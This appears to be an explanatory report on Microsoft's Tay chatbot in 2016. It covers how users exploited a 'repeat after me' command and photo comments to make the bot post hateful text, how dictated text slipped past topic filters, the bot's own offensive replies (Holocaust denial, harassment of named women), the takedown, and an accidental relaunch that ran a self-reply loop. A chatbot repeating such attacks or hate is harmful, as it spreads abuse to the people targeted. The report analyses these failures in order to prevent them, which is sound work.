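Thomas thought the sentence was typical of a program that generates text from a large collection of writing. He believed the program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, then put Gervais into a sentence where he did not belong. He suggested that the same sentence structure could have produced the statement that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. If he is right, data from before the launch would be enough to explain the tweet.

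If the answer came from retrieval, an older tweet must have contained almost the same sentence, perhaps as somebody's joke about Gervais. Merity does not mention one. If it came from online learning, other users must have written to Tay about Hitler and atheism before it gave this answer. That is possible, because people on /pol/ were writing to Tay about Hitler from about 2 pm Eastern time. But the copy of the tweet in The Verge's article shows only a date, so Tay may have sent it before they started.

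New America reports that Tay answered the question "Did the Holocaust happen?" with "It was made up" and a clapping-hands emoji. Tay was again answering a question, so the exchange as reported does not fit dictation. But the evidence is weaker than for the Gervais tweet, because New America took the example from Gizmodo, which had warned that some circulating screenshots might be forgeries.

New America explains Tay's answer about the Holocaust as word association. In its account, Tay could identify "the Holocaust" as a noun and draw associations from its training material and from what it had encountered since. This explanation fits both old data and online learning.

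If old data was the cause, it may have contained a real denial of the Holocaust, as Merity's account suggests, but it need not have contained anything offensive. People write "it was made up" about rumours, film plots and excuses. Suppose somebody once asked "did that fight really happen?" and a friend answered "it was made up". A program that looks for similar questions could give the same answer to a question about the Holocaust, without understanding what the answer denied. Cleaning the data would not have prevented this, because the original exchange was harmless.

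If online learning was the cause, users must have sent Tay similar denials earlier in the day, and Tay should have given this answer more often in the evening than in the morning. This is difficult to test with the surviving tweets. XiaoIce chose at random among its best candidate answers. If Tay did the same, it would have given different answers to the same question all day without learning anything.

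The Verge found replies that fit this pattern. Some users sent Tay the name Bruce Jenner, the former name of Caitlyn Jenner, an Olympic champion who had come out as a transgender woman in 2015. One of Tay's replies praised her as a hero and a beautiful woman, while another denied that she was a woman. Users had not dictated either reply. A collection of tweets by many people would contain both opinions, so a hostile answer after a friendly one does not show that Tay had changed. Evidence of a change would require many answers to the same question, with a growing proportion of hostile ones.

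Old data is the simpler explanation for the Gervais and Holocaust replies. Microsoft confirmed that it had built Tay from public data, whereas nobody outside the company has shown that one user's messages changed Tay's replies to another user. The lack of such proof is only weak evidence against online learning, because outsiders could hardly have detected a small effect in one day of tweets.

### Comments on photos

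Users could also get offensive tweets out of Tay by sending it pictures. According to an article excerpt on Microsoft's news site, Tay responded to a selfie of Lili Cheng, the 51-year-old director of the lab that developed it, by calling her the "cougar in the room". "Cougar" is slang for an older woman who pursues younger men.

Merity noted that Tay had only a small number of phrases for such comments, which made the feature easy to exploit. A user who had seen a few of them could look for a picture that gave them an ugly meaning. A compliment such as "looking sharp" is harmless under a selfie but praises Hitler under a picture of him, and somebody did send Tay such a picture. Tay could produce a tweet like this without a command, hateful training data or learning. Lee's apology, as Durusau quotes it, refers to inappropriate "words and images", so Microsoft may have counted these tweets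 among the damage.

### Which records would settle the matter

None of the outside analysts had Tay's code or logs. Thomas acknowledged that he also lacked Microsoft's test results and procedures. He wrote that he might be wrong and that he hoped somebody would produce contrary evidence. Merity had no details of the model. Ottenheimer had the conversations but not the program that produced the replies.

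Other researchers also wanted Microsoft to disclose more. Hammond hoped, half in jest, that Tay would come back and explain on Reddit where each of its tweets came from. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studied automated news bots at the University of Maryland, said in Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that openness about the training data and method might have softened the backlash, because people who saw bias in a tweet could have examined both.

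A complete log of messages and replies, with times and user names, would show what proportion of the offensive tweets followed "repeat after me" and how many Tay sent before anyone used the command. Those earlier tweets must have had another cause. If the log marked a reply as retrieved, it would point to old data if the line had entered the store before 23 March, and to online learning if it had entered that day.

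Engineers would need an experiment to find out why Tay generated offensive replies of its own. They could put the same questions many times to a copy of the model from before the launch and a copy from the moment of the shutdown. If both gave offensive answers equally often, the day's conversations had probably not made Tay more offensive. If the later copy gave them more often, the engineers could repeat the day's learning without the trolls' messages and see whether the difference disappeared.

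## Why Microsoft's filters and tests did not prevent it

Microsoft had released Tay with safeguards that should have stopped at least some of its offensive tweets, whether Tay copied them, took them from old data or learned them from users. After the shutdown, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the company had put in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay "under a variety of conditions" (quoted in Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020, *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*). Microsoft also had almost two years of experience with XiaoIce. Lee did not describe the filters or give any test results, so outsiders have to infer from Tay's behaviour what the safeguards covered.

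### Filters on data, words and topics

Microsoft said it had "cleaned and filtered" the public data behind Tay, which should have kept hateful lines out of the material Tay used for its replies. The technology journalist Sofia Wyciślik-Wilson concluded from Tay's first day that Microsoft had not done this very well. Even careful cleaning would have left in harmless lines, such as "it was made up", that become offensive in a new context. Cleaning the data also does nothing about text that users send after the launch.

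Reports conflict on whether Tay had a filter for offensive words. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had "some filters for vulgarity and the like", while Ingram wrote in Fortune that the company had apparently not filtered specific terms, even racist labels and common expletives. Any such filter must have been weak, because Tay called Zoë Quinn a "whore" and, according to Business Insider, used the n-word "quite a bit". Both words would be on any basic list of blocked words. If BuzzFeed's sources were right, perhaps the filter checked only the training data or users' messages, or some of Tay's replies bypassed it.

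A topic filter checks the user's message for listed subjects and, when it finds one, sends a prepared answer instead of finding a reply in the usual way. In *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, Caroline Sinders (2016), who designed and tested chatbot software, wrote that Microsoft had set up such a filter for Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. She said there was nothing similar for Gamergate, rape or domestic violence. *TayTweets with Trolls*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, also mentions that Tay avoided discussing Garner's death.

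Russell Thomas, however, cited Gamergate on Exploring Possibility Space as an example of an anti-trolling rule. He and Sinders could both be right if Microsoft's staff added the rule on launch day, as The Washington Post suspected. One of the replies that made the Post suspicious was "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly," according to the copy of its article at the AI Incident Database. Alternatively, the rule may have existed from the start but matched only some ways of naming the controversy. In either case, it protected Tay only on a subject that somebody at Microsoft had foreseen or noticed.

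### Why the topic list did not stop dictated text

The command "repeat after me" mentions no forbidden subject. The user's next message might, but Tay repeated it instead of choosing a reply, so a filter that ran only when Tay chose a reply would not have run. This would explain how the user in BuzzFeed's example got around Tay's refusal to comment.

Microsoft could have run the topic list on the dictated text as well, or checked every tweet just before posting it. Checking before posting is safer because it works however the bot produced the text. Parker Higgins, who makes bots, thought it was simple to keep them from using slurs. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* quotes him as saying, "You just add one more line." MIT Technology Review suggested that Microsoft should have prevented Tay from repeating comments at all.

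Checks on the user's message and checks on the bot's own text catch different things. For example, MIT Technology Review's reporter was teasing Tay about whether it preferred Katy Perry or Taylor Swift when it answered "taylor swift rapes us daily". Rivas and colleagues mention that Tay captioned a photo of a Nazi leader "swag alert". The table shows how simple filters listing "Hitler", "Holocaust" and "rape" would have handled these and other tweets.

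| What Tay posted | Check on the user's message | Check on Tay's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Hitler | Misses it, because the user asked about atheism | Catches "Hitler" |
| "taylor swift rapes us daily" | Misses it, because the user wrote about pop singers | Catches "rape" |
| "It was made up", about the Holocaust | Catches "Holocaust" | Misses it |
| "swag alert" on a photo of a Nazi leader | Misses it, because the user sent a picture | Misses it |
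| Dictated praise of Hitler | Catches it only if the check also runs on dictated text | Catches "Hitler" |

Word lists also block harmless text. A filter that rejects any tweet containing the letters "rape" also rejects one about grapes, and a ban on "Holocaust" would stop the bot from saying that the Holocaust happened. Tay's claim that Jews were behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 contained no slur, so a list could have caught it only by banning "Jews" or "9/11".

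Boing Boing (2016) quotes Rob Dubbin, who had to keep adjusting his bot, Olivia Taters, because it produced text that got past his filters. A check on Tay's outgoing text would probably have stopped many of its worst tweets, but someone would still have had to watch for the rest.

### User studies and stress tests

A user study can reveal that a bot's jokes aren't funny or that its answers confuse people. It is less likely to reveal how the bot responds to someone trying to embarrass its maker, because people who agree to help a company test a product usually use it as intended.

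Such studies are also small compared with a public launch. If one user in a thousand would try to make a bot post abuse, a study with 50 participants would have about a 5 percent chance of including at least one of them, while Tay's first 50,000 followers would include about 50. Lee did not say how many people took part in Microsoft's studies. On Twitter, anyone who found a weakness could also show it to other users, so the risk grew faster than the number of users.

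The purpose of the stress tests is less clear. In software, a stress test often checks that a system keeps working under heavy load, but it can also check how the system handles difficult or hostile input. Lee wrote that the tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which sounds more like testing whether the bot was pleasant than whether it could withstand attacks. He also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for "many types of abuses", so its staff had presumably tried some hostile messages. They either did not try the repeat command or did not see a danger in it.

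Lee called Twitter the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users and said that Microsoft expected to learn more from the increased interaction, so the public launch was itself the next test. Microsoft could have added an intermediate stage before the launch, for instance by letting Tay answer a few thousand accounts while its staff read the replies.

### The inference from XiaoIce

Business Insider reported Lee as explaining that the team had not anticipated the attack because XiaoIce had never had this kind of problem. In the sentence it quotes, Lee says only that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The explanation is still plausible, since Lee did say that the good experience with XiaoIce had led Microsoft to try a similar bot elsewhere.

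XiaoIce's record was good evidence of Tay's safety only if people had tried hard to corrupt XiaoIce and failed. If hardly anyone had tried, the record showed only that XiaoIce was popular. Several differences between the two bots might explain why Tay had so much more trouble.

Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025) quotes Yongdong Wang, whose group built XiaoIce, as saying that users were willing to confide in it as they would in human friends. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics cites a New York Times report that people often turned to it with a broken heart or after losing a job. Someone in that situation has little reason to provoke the bot, and in a private chat nobody else would see its answer. Tay's answers were public by default, and people joined in after seeing what others had made it post. The public setting is therefore the best-supported cause of Tay's trouble,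 though it may not explain XiaoIce's good record. XiaoIce also had users on Weibo, a public network, and people abused Tay on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe as well as on Twitter.

The Markkula Center also quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suggested that China's tight control of speech might have protected XiaoIce. Users there risk losing their accounts, and censors delete messages about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Bright presented this as intuition and offered no evidence that censors had ever kept abusive messages from XiaoIce. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan and had seen nothing like the attack on Tay. Japan has no comparable censorship, so a bot can evidently avoid such attacks without it.

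Microsoft's team could not reuse Chinese-language lists of forbidden words and prepared answers in English, so it would have had to write new ones and learn which subjects American trolls like to bring up. It is reasonable to guess that gaps in this work caused Tay's failure, but nobody has shown that they did.

According to Model View Culture, XiaoIce's team had installed measures to screen out objectionable material, with attention to Chinese taboos. Zhou and colleagues later described such measures in detail, including prepared answers to improper messages. XiaoIce may have stayed out of trouble because its filters were better than Tay's, regardless of country or network, but Microsoft has not published a comparison. The filters, country and network all differed between the two bots, so their records cannot show how much each mattered.

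### A hundred tweets a minute

Filters and tests would have mattered less if people had read Tay's tweets before they went out, but Microsoft could not have had both human review and instant replies. Tay sent 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America, or 100 a minute. A person who needs ten seconds to read a tweet and the message it answers can check six a minute, so it would have taken seventeen people reading without a break to keep up with the average, and more in busy periods. When Tay briefly came back on 30 March, it sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, according to Know Your Meme, or 280 a minute. Tay also answered within a second, which is faster than anyone could check a reply.

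The AI expert Azeem Azhar, quoted by Ingram, suggested that Microsoft could have moderated Tay by hand for the first few days, "even if that had meant slower responses". To limit the risk with his own bot, Dubbin had it reply only to people who followed it, and he deleted offensive tweets by hand. He was astonished by how much Tay posted, and Sarah Jeong, who interviewed him for Motherboard, pointed out that his approach would be impossible at that rate. Tay even replied to people who had not written to it. The bot maker Allison Parrish, quoted by Exolymph, said it answered her after she had merely shared a post that mentioned its account.

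Even rare failures add up at this volume. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran his own bot, told Popular Science that most bots that reply to people are open to attacks designed to make political statements, even if this happens "only 0.05% of the time". His figure was offhand, but at that rate 96,000 tweets would include 48 failures, more than enough to supply the examples in news reports about Tay.

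### Earlier warnings

Microsoft had a recent example of a company's bot being misused. In 2015, Coca-Cola launched a bot that retweeted messages from fans, and according to Ingram, the publisher Gawker Media got it to retweet excerpts from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The bot could embarrass Coca-Cola without learning anything because, like Tay when users gave it the repeat command, it published strangers' words on a company account without an adequate check.

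Chatbots had also long repeated users' words. Ingram compares Tay with SmarterChild, an early bot that did this to keep people talking. SmarterChild ran on messaging networks, where normally only the person who typed an insult would have seen it repeated. On Twitter, Tay repeated insults publicly under Microsoft's name. In an Autostraddle discussion among bot makers, one participant made the general point that a bot in a private chat is very different from one on a platform with many people. Boing Boing wrote that Microsoft had neglected even the most basic precautions known in the field.

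### Hostile testing or quality control

Fortune noted that Lee did not say what the "critical oversight" was. Thomas took him to mean that Microsoft had not tested Tay enough against trolls. Thomas disagreed, and blamed poor software quality control for leaving the repeat command in the public version. In his follow-up post on Exploring Possibility Space, he added that there were probably other hidden commands the trolls had not found.

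The two diagnoses call for different remedies. A hostile tester attacks the finished bot and might miss a hidden command. Twitter users took more than eleven hours to find this one, and they found it by accident. A quality control reviewer can go through a list of the rules that programmers have written and check whether each belongs in the public version. Such a reviewer could have found the command without trying any insults. Thomas suspected that Tay had no dedicated quality engineers because it was a research project, but he admitted that he had not seen Microsoft's procedures or organisation charts.

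Which diagnosis is better depends on whether Microsoft meant the public to have the command. Thomas thought it was a leftover, but BuzzFeed News calls it a game and lists it among Tay's "playful" functions, and Ingram wrote that Microsoft designed Tay to repeat users' statements to engage them. If the command was deliberate, Lee's explanation would be closer to the truth, because a quality check might only have confirmed that the command worked. To find the problem, somebody would have had to ask what a troll would do with it.

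Neither diagnosis explains the offensive replies that nobody dictated, such as the remark about Taylor Swift, which came up in banter with a journalist, without an attack or a hidden command. In MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond said Tay failed because it "had no idea what it was saying". He thought lists of forbidden terms and human moderators would only make it look smarter. He wanted Tay to know just enough about conversation to recognise when somebody was playing with it, and to name its source when it tweeted something a user had taught it. Naming the source would have spoiled much of the fun of dictating tweets, because the user's name would have appeared beside the tweet, even in a screenshot. It would not have helped with offensive replies that came from Microsoft's own data.

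## How Tay was taken offline, and put back online by accident

Microsoft took several steps over a week, which most accounts summarize by saying that it "shut down" Tay. It deleted tweets while the bot was still running, stopped the bot from replying and posted a farewell message. It then left the account public for six days, and made it private only after the bot had accidentally come back online. Staff may also have changed some of Tay's answers on the first day, but the evidence for this is weak.

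| Step | Eastern time | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting individual tweets | 23 March, by about 10:50 pm; again on 30 March | Microsoft or Twitter |
| Changing Tay's answers about Gamergate (disputed) | 23 March, hour unknown | Microsoft |
| Stopping the replies | Between 10:45 pm on 23 March and 12:20 am on 24 March | Microsoft, or Twitter by cutting off the bot's access |
| Posting the farewell tweet | 24 March, 12:20 am | Microsoft |
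| Stopping the bot again | 30 March, probably by about 3:40 am | Microsoft, or Twitter by cutting off the bot's access |
| Making the account private | 30 March, in the morning | Microsoft |

Microsoft could take all these steps itself because it ran both the program and the account. The press reports attribute all of them to Microsoft, not Twitter. But some of the wording is misleading. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, wrote that Microsoft "suspended the account" after the offensive tweets. Only Twitter can suspend a Twitter account, and a suspended account disappears from view. Tay's account stayed visible.

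### The sixteen hours

The sixteen hours usually cited for Tay are the time between its first tweet and its last. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot and the internet gave it a crash* (2016) puts the first tweet at 1:14 pm. TechCabal is a Nigerian site, and 1:14 pm in Lagos was 8:14 am on the American East Coast, the time Know Your Meme gives.

The tweet's ID number confirms this. Twitter includes the posting time in each tweet's ID, and dividing the ID by 2²² (4,194,304) gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. For the tweet that TechCabal shows as Tay's first, this works out to 8:14:39 am Eastern on 23 March.

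Tay's last tweet that night was "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx", followed by a heart. A dataset of Tay's tweets on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, dates it to 04:20:27 UTC on 24 March (12:20:27 am Eastern). Tay's first day on Twitter therefore lasted 16 hours, 5 minutes and 48 seconds.

Some sources say Tay was online for longer. Business Insider later wrote that Microsoft had shut Tay down after 24 hours, which is probably rounding. The blogger Hobson dated the shutdown to 25 March, two days after the launch. However, *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* (Hernandez, 2016), published on 24 March, reported that Microsoft said it had already taken Tay offline. Hobson may have merged the shutdown with the apology Microsoft published on 25 March.

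Sixteen hours may overstate how long Tay was answering people. Nearly all of its tweets were replies, but the farewell tweet was addressed to nobody, and both Hernandez and Know Your Meme attribute it to Microsoft's staff. The last reply before it in the Hugging Face dataset was sent at 10:45:46 pm Eastern, almost 95 minutes earlier. If no later replies are missing, Tay answered people for about fourteen and a half hours.

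The dataset on Hugging Face also suggests that Tay slowed down before it stopped. It has 100 replies from the 100 seconds before 9:50:50 pm, or one a second. The next 100 stretch over twelve minutes, with only about five a minute from 9:56 pm onwards.

Microsoft may have throttled the bot at that point, though no report mentions this. Whoever compiled the dataset may also have missed most of the later tweets. Deletions alone are an unlikely explanation, because Microsoft would have had to remove about nine in ten tweets, most of them presumably harmless.

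All these times are for Twitter. The press followed Tay's Twitter account and didn't record when the bot stopped answering elsewhere. Hernandez reported that a banner on Tay's website said the bot was "going offline for a while to absorb it all". This presumably included the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe.

### Deleting tweets while Tay was running

Digital Trends reported that Microsoft had been "rapidly deleting" Tay's negative tweets before it decided to turn the bot off. Bailiwick Express, a Channel Islands news site, reported that the deleted replies included a conspiracy theory about 11 September and praise of Hitler.

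Microsoft must have started deleting Tay's offensive tweets at least an hour and a half before the farewell, because someone objected to the deletions in a tweet posted at about 10:50 pm Eastern on 23 March, judging by its ID. TechCabal embedded that tweet in a report that some people wanted the offensive tweets left up as a reminder of how dangerous AI could become. Know Your Meme, relying on the site SocialHax, says the deletions went on throughout the day.

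Deleting a tweet removes it from the account but doesn't change the program that produced it. As long as the command "repeat after me" worked, a user could make Tay post the same sentence again a moment later. Hobson compared the deletions to a game of Whack-a-Mole that Microsoft couldn't win. Each offensive tweet also stayed public until somebody found it.

Reports differ on whether Microsoft deleted all of Tay's offensive tweets. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) says it did. Hernandez, writing the same day, found several still among the 96,000 tweets on the account. Hernandez is more likely to be right, since even one remaining tweet would disprove AFP's claim, though Microsoft may have deleted more between the two articles.

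### Whether staff edited Tay's answers

The suspicion that Microsoft's staff were also changing Tay's replies comes mainly from the near-identical answers about Gamergate that The Washington Post had noticed. Gizmodo wrote that the bot seemed "hard-wired" to reject the controversy. Some users protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay against what they saw as Microsoft's editing of the bot, but they could see only the same tweets and deletions as everyone else.

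Staff could have typed these answers by hand, or a rule could have produced them, as Russell Thomas suggested on the blog Exploring Possibility Space.

Tay's surviving tweets support him. Between 9:49 and 9:51 pm, Tay sent three people the line "I lerve tweeting. But I crush chatting. DM me! <3". Within about nine minutes, it also posted four versions of a tweet saying that it learned by talking to humans, all with the hashtag #WednesdayWisdom. Somebody had evidently prepared several wordings of the same message for the bot to choose from. Near-identical answers were therefore normal for Tay, and it could have produced the ones about Gamergate without a person typing them.

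It is still unclear whether Microsoft added the Gamergate rule on launch day or earlier. The times of all of Tay's answers about Gamergate would help settle this, because a rule added during the day would have changed the answers abruptly.

Know Your Meme makes the broader claim, again citing SocialHax, that Microsoft altered Tay's "learning capabilities" during the day. That would be a more serious intervention than deleting tweets or adding a prepared answer. The claim also presupposes that Tay was learning from its users at the time, which nobody outside Microsoft has established.

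### What stopping the bot could not undo

Once Tay stopped replying, nobody could get new offensive tweets out of it, but its account stayed public. Some days later, Hobson invited his readers to look through Tay's "Tweets and Replies" page for the better conversations, and anyone could still find the remaining offensive tweets there.

Microsoft had deleted Tay's most inflammatory tweets days before the bot returned on 30 March, but screenshots of them remained. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* reported the return and again showed Tay denying the Holocaust and calling for genocide.

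Visibrain's *How Twitter reacted to Microsoft’s racist chatbot disaster* (2016) counted 133,160 tweets about the incident between Wednesday morning and Friday afternoon, compared with about 96,000 by Tay. Visibrain sells software for monitoring social media and made the count with its own product. Many of the tweets about the incident may not have repeated anything offensive, but Microsoft could not delete any of them because other people had posted them.

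Some of Tay's tweets harmed individuals. Besides Zoë Quinn, New America names Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games, as someone Tay helped to harass. Deleting a tweet about either woman might keep more people from seeing it, but many already had.

### The return of 30 March

Tay came back online on Wednesday, 30 March, at about 3 am Eastern, or midnight at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return*. Meyer's description of the flood includes a user's tweet whose ID dates it to 3:22 am, so the flood had probably started by then.

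Tay posted that it was smoking kush, a type of cannabis, in front of the police. The Register's *Microsoft's bigoted teen bot flirts with illegali-Tay in brief comeback* (2016) credits the site VentureBeat with the screenshot. Tay also called itself "the lamest piece of technology", as SiliconANGLE reported, and wrote "I blame it on the alcohol". Then it began repeating the message "You are too fast, please take a rest".

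The order of these tweets is uncertain. SiliconANGLE puts the drug tweet first, then the complaint about itself, then the repeated message. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Tay returns to Twitter to reveal she's all about that kush* (2016) also puts the drug tweet before the repeated message. City AM's *Tay, Microsoft’s racist chatbot, made a tired and emotional return last night* (2016) has Tay telling people to rest for a few minutes before it tweeted about drugs. Nobody published the times of the tweets, and the bot may have mixed the two kinds.

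ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy* attributes the count of 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes to Thomas. The count is consistent with Meyer's "several times per second" and with the account's total, which ZDNet gives as 100,000 before Microsoft started deleting tweets again.

Meyer wrote that the flood took over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Tay had sent 96,000 tweets on its first day without doing this, because of how Twitter handled replies. A tweet that began with a username appeared only in the feeds of people who followed both the sender and that user. Most of Tay's followers would therefore not have seen its replies to strangers unless they visited its page, but Tay's replies to itself went to everyone who followed it.

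ZDNet reported that some people still received a flood of tweets after unfollowing Tay, and that some could stop it only by blocking the account. This may be because Tay was talking to itself "and several other accounts", as Meyer wrote, and Twitter notifies people of tweets that name them, whether or not they follow the sender.

### The likely loop

Microsoft has not explained why Tay kept repeating itself. Business Insider offered a guess, which is still the most plausible explanation. It supposed that "You are too fast" was an automatic answer to anyone who wrote to Tay too often, and that the bot had somehow sent it to itself. In that case, the loop would have worked roughly like this:

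1. The program looks for tweets that name @TayandYou and treats each one as a message to answer.
2. If an account sends too many messages in a short time, the program sends it the warning instead of an ordinary reply.
3. One of Tay's own tweets happens to name @TayandYou. The program takes it for a new message and replies to the sender, which is Tay.
4. That reply also names @TayandYou, so the program answers it as well. After a few rounds, Tay has exceeded the limit and gets the warning.
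5. The warning is itself a tweet that names @TayandYou. The program answers it with another warning, and so on until somebody stops it.

Once the loop had started, it could continue without any more messages from users. A message limit normally protects a program from overload, but here the bot sent another message each time it applied the limit. The designers could have prevented this by making the bot ignore its own tweets, or send the warning once and then stop replying.

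Tay's tweets from 23 March may explain how the loop began. When several people were in a conversation, Tay's replies named all of them, but it never named itself in the 200 or so replies that Hugging Face lists from around 9:50 that evening. The program apparently removed Tay's own username from the list of names. If that step was missing or broken in the version Microsoft was testing a week later, an ordinary group conversation would have been enough to start the loop. This is an inference from the tweets, since Microsoft has not published the code of either version.

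The Register thought that users were bombarding Tay with messages to derail it. This may have triggered the first warnings, and it would explain those sent to other people. NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* says the message went to hundreds of Twitter profiles. But the bombardment cannot explain why Tay addressed the warning to itself. Curious users may have triggered the limit, and Tay's loop of warnings to itself may then have continued without them.

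### Microsoft's explanation and the second takedown

Some people suspected that hackers had taken over the account, and The Register at first reported that Microsoft had neither confirmed nor denied it. Microsoft then said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay on Twitter "for a brief period of time" during testing. NDTV reports that the company was fixing the previous week's problems at the time.

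ZDNet concluded that nobody had hacked Tay. The conclusion rests on Microsoft's word, but it is easy to believe, because a hacker would probably not have used an account with 200,000 followers to post a warning about message limits.

Microsoft also said in its statement that Tay "remains offline while we make adjustments", implying that the bot had been offline all along except for the accidental return. The company did not say in the statement what the test was for, why the program had access to the public account, or who noticed the mistake.

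In the second takedown, the flood of tweets ended, and Business Insider found that Tay no longer answered tweets or direct messages. Microsoft made the account private, so that only existing followers could see its tweets, and began deleting them. ZDNet saw the total drop from 100,000 to 98,900, and it was still falling.

The Independent's *TayTweets* states that Microsoft had made the account "public again" that morning, which would mean it had been private since the first takedown. This conflicts with Hobson's invitation to browse the tweets, and with Digital Trends, which said after the first takedown that the account was still up and did not report it as private until after the relaunch. The Independent probably meant that the bot had become active again.

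Most of Tay's tweets were still on the account when Neff and Nagy counted them at the end of April. SiliconANGLE wrote that Microsoft had deleted them all, but the site seems to have mistaken hidden tweets for deleted ones.

Making the account private cut off public access to most of Tay's tweets. In April, Heinz, in *TayTweets Dataset*, asked other internet researchers whether anyone had collected them, because she had not set up her own software in time. The answer was that the Internet Archive had a few snapshots. Another message on the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) mailing list pointed out that Twitter presumably still had everything in its databases. It also raised the question of whether Twitter was protecting Microsoft's privacy, or even Tay's, as it would any other user's. The thousands of ordinary replies were not easy to find, unlike screenshots of the worst tweets.

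### Offline but still connected

To post on Twitter, a bot needs a running program, an account, and credentials, which are a kind of password that Twitter issues so that the program can post through the account. Stopping the program takes the bot offline but leaves the account and credentials in place. If somebody runs the program again, even on a test computer, it can post to the public.

Tay's tweets on 30 March appeared on its real account, so the program Microsoft was running must have been connected to that account. Microsoft may have left working credentials in the test version, or somebody may have switched on the wrong version. In either case, nothing stopped the program from tweeting publicly once it was running.

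Several precautions could have made the mistake less harmful:

| Precaution | What would have happened on 30 March |
|---|---|
| Make the account private after the first takedown | Existing followers would still have received the flood, but nobody else could have read it |
| Withdraw the program's credentials | Twitter would have rejected the tweets |
| Test with a separate, private account | The tweets would have appeared only there |
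| Save replies to a file during tests | Nothing would have reached Twitter |
| Limit the total number of tweets per minute | The loop would have run, but much more slowly |

Microsoft is known to have made the account private afterwards, but this would have done little for the people worst affected by the flood of tweets, because they were already following Tay. Withdrawing the credentials would have protected them. Microsoft could have done this on 24 March and issued new credentials once Tay was ready to return. Somebody would then have had to reconnect the program to the account on purpose before it could tweet again.

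## Microsoft's apology, the dispute over blame and the successor bot

Microsoft explained Tay's failure three times in two days. It said in a statement on 24 March that "as it learns", the bot gave some inappropriate answers, which reflected how some people were talking to it. In another statement that day, quoted by the Eticas Foundation, a spokesperson called Tay a "machine learning project" but blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee apologised in a blog post on 25 March and called the effort a "coordinated attack".

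### What Microsoft admitted

The two statements of 24 March imply different views of who was to blame. If Tay picked up its language from conversations, it worked as Microsoft had designed it and the design was the mistake, but if users abused one of its features, they share the blame. Neither statement, as quoted in the press, contains an apology or an admission of error. The phrase "commenting skills" could mean the repeat command, the remarks on photos or Tay's replies in general.

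Lee went much further, according to eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016). He wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry", that it had made a "critical oversight", and that "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Lee clearly accepted responsibility for a failure of foresight, but in the passages that the press quoted, he did not say that Microsoft had been wrong to let a bot answer strangers in public without anyone checking its tweets.

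He also wrote that the offensive tweets did not represent "how we designed Tay". This is hard to accept for the dictated tweets, because somebody at Microsoft very probably wrote the repeat command, and it worked as intended.

Lee did not explain what the "vulnerability" was, and Microsoft may have had good reason not to describe a weakness that its other bots could share. He wrote that Microsoft was working to fix it. A programmer can remove a repeat command in minutes, so a fix still under way a day after the shutdown might have concerned something larger, such as the filters or the way Tay learned. But companies often speak loosely when they say they are working on a fix.

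IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Lee as writing that Tay would return only when "we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent". Outsiders could not check this condition, because it depended on Microsoft's own confidence and included no test for the bot to pass. It also covered only malicious users. Tay had made its remark about Taylor Swift during harmless banter with a journalist, so a bot could have met Lee's condition and still posted something similar.

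The accidental return five days later was unrelated to the condition. On 2 April, NDTV (2016) reported that Microsoft still planned to reintroduce Tay, but the company never did, at least not under that name.

In a more general defence, Lee wrote that Microsoft would try to limit technical exploits but "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". If he was right, a company building a bot for the public has to accept some public failures. His critics doubted that Microsoft had needed Tay's failure to learn that people on Twitter can be abusive. Motherboard thought Microsoft seemed to have missed this completely, and that Lee was trying to explain the omission by pointing to XiaoIce's good record in China.

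### Users, designers or both

Some people blamed only the users. The Daily Parker's *Sad day for AIs everywhere* (2016) quotes a press report saying that Tay's racism was "not a product of Microsoft or of Tay itself". According to the report, Tay was just software trying to learn how people talk, and it did not know what racism was.

Caroline Sinders disagreed. In a passage that Neff and Nagy quote, she wrote that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw". She called releasing a talking bot on Twitter a large oversight, given the site's long history of harassment, especially of women. In her view the results were "not bugs; they are features", because Microsoft had put them into software that the public used. She was wrong that Tay talked to people only on Twitter, but the error barely weakens her argument, since most of the public abuse took place there.

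Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, made a similar point about designers who never ask how somebody could use their product to hurt people. A designer who had asked might have checked Tay's outgoing tweets for slurs.

Ethan Chiel, who wrote Fusion's report on the forum users, blamed them but added that "this is on Microsoft too". He argued that companies should not casually put bots that are easy to abuse on a service with a massive abuse problem.

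It is reasonable to blame both Microsoft and the users, because one party's guilt does not reduce the other's. If a newspaper printed every letter within a second of receiving it, and a reader sent in a libel, both would be at fault. Lee also blames both to some extent in his post, since he describes an attack and admits an oversight.

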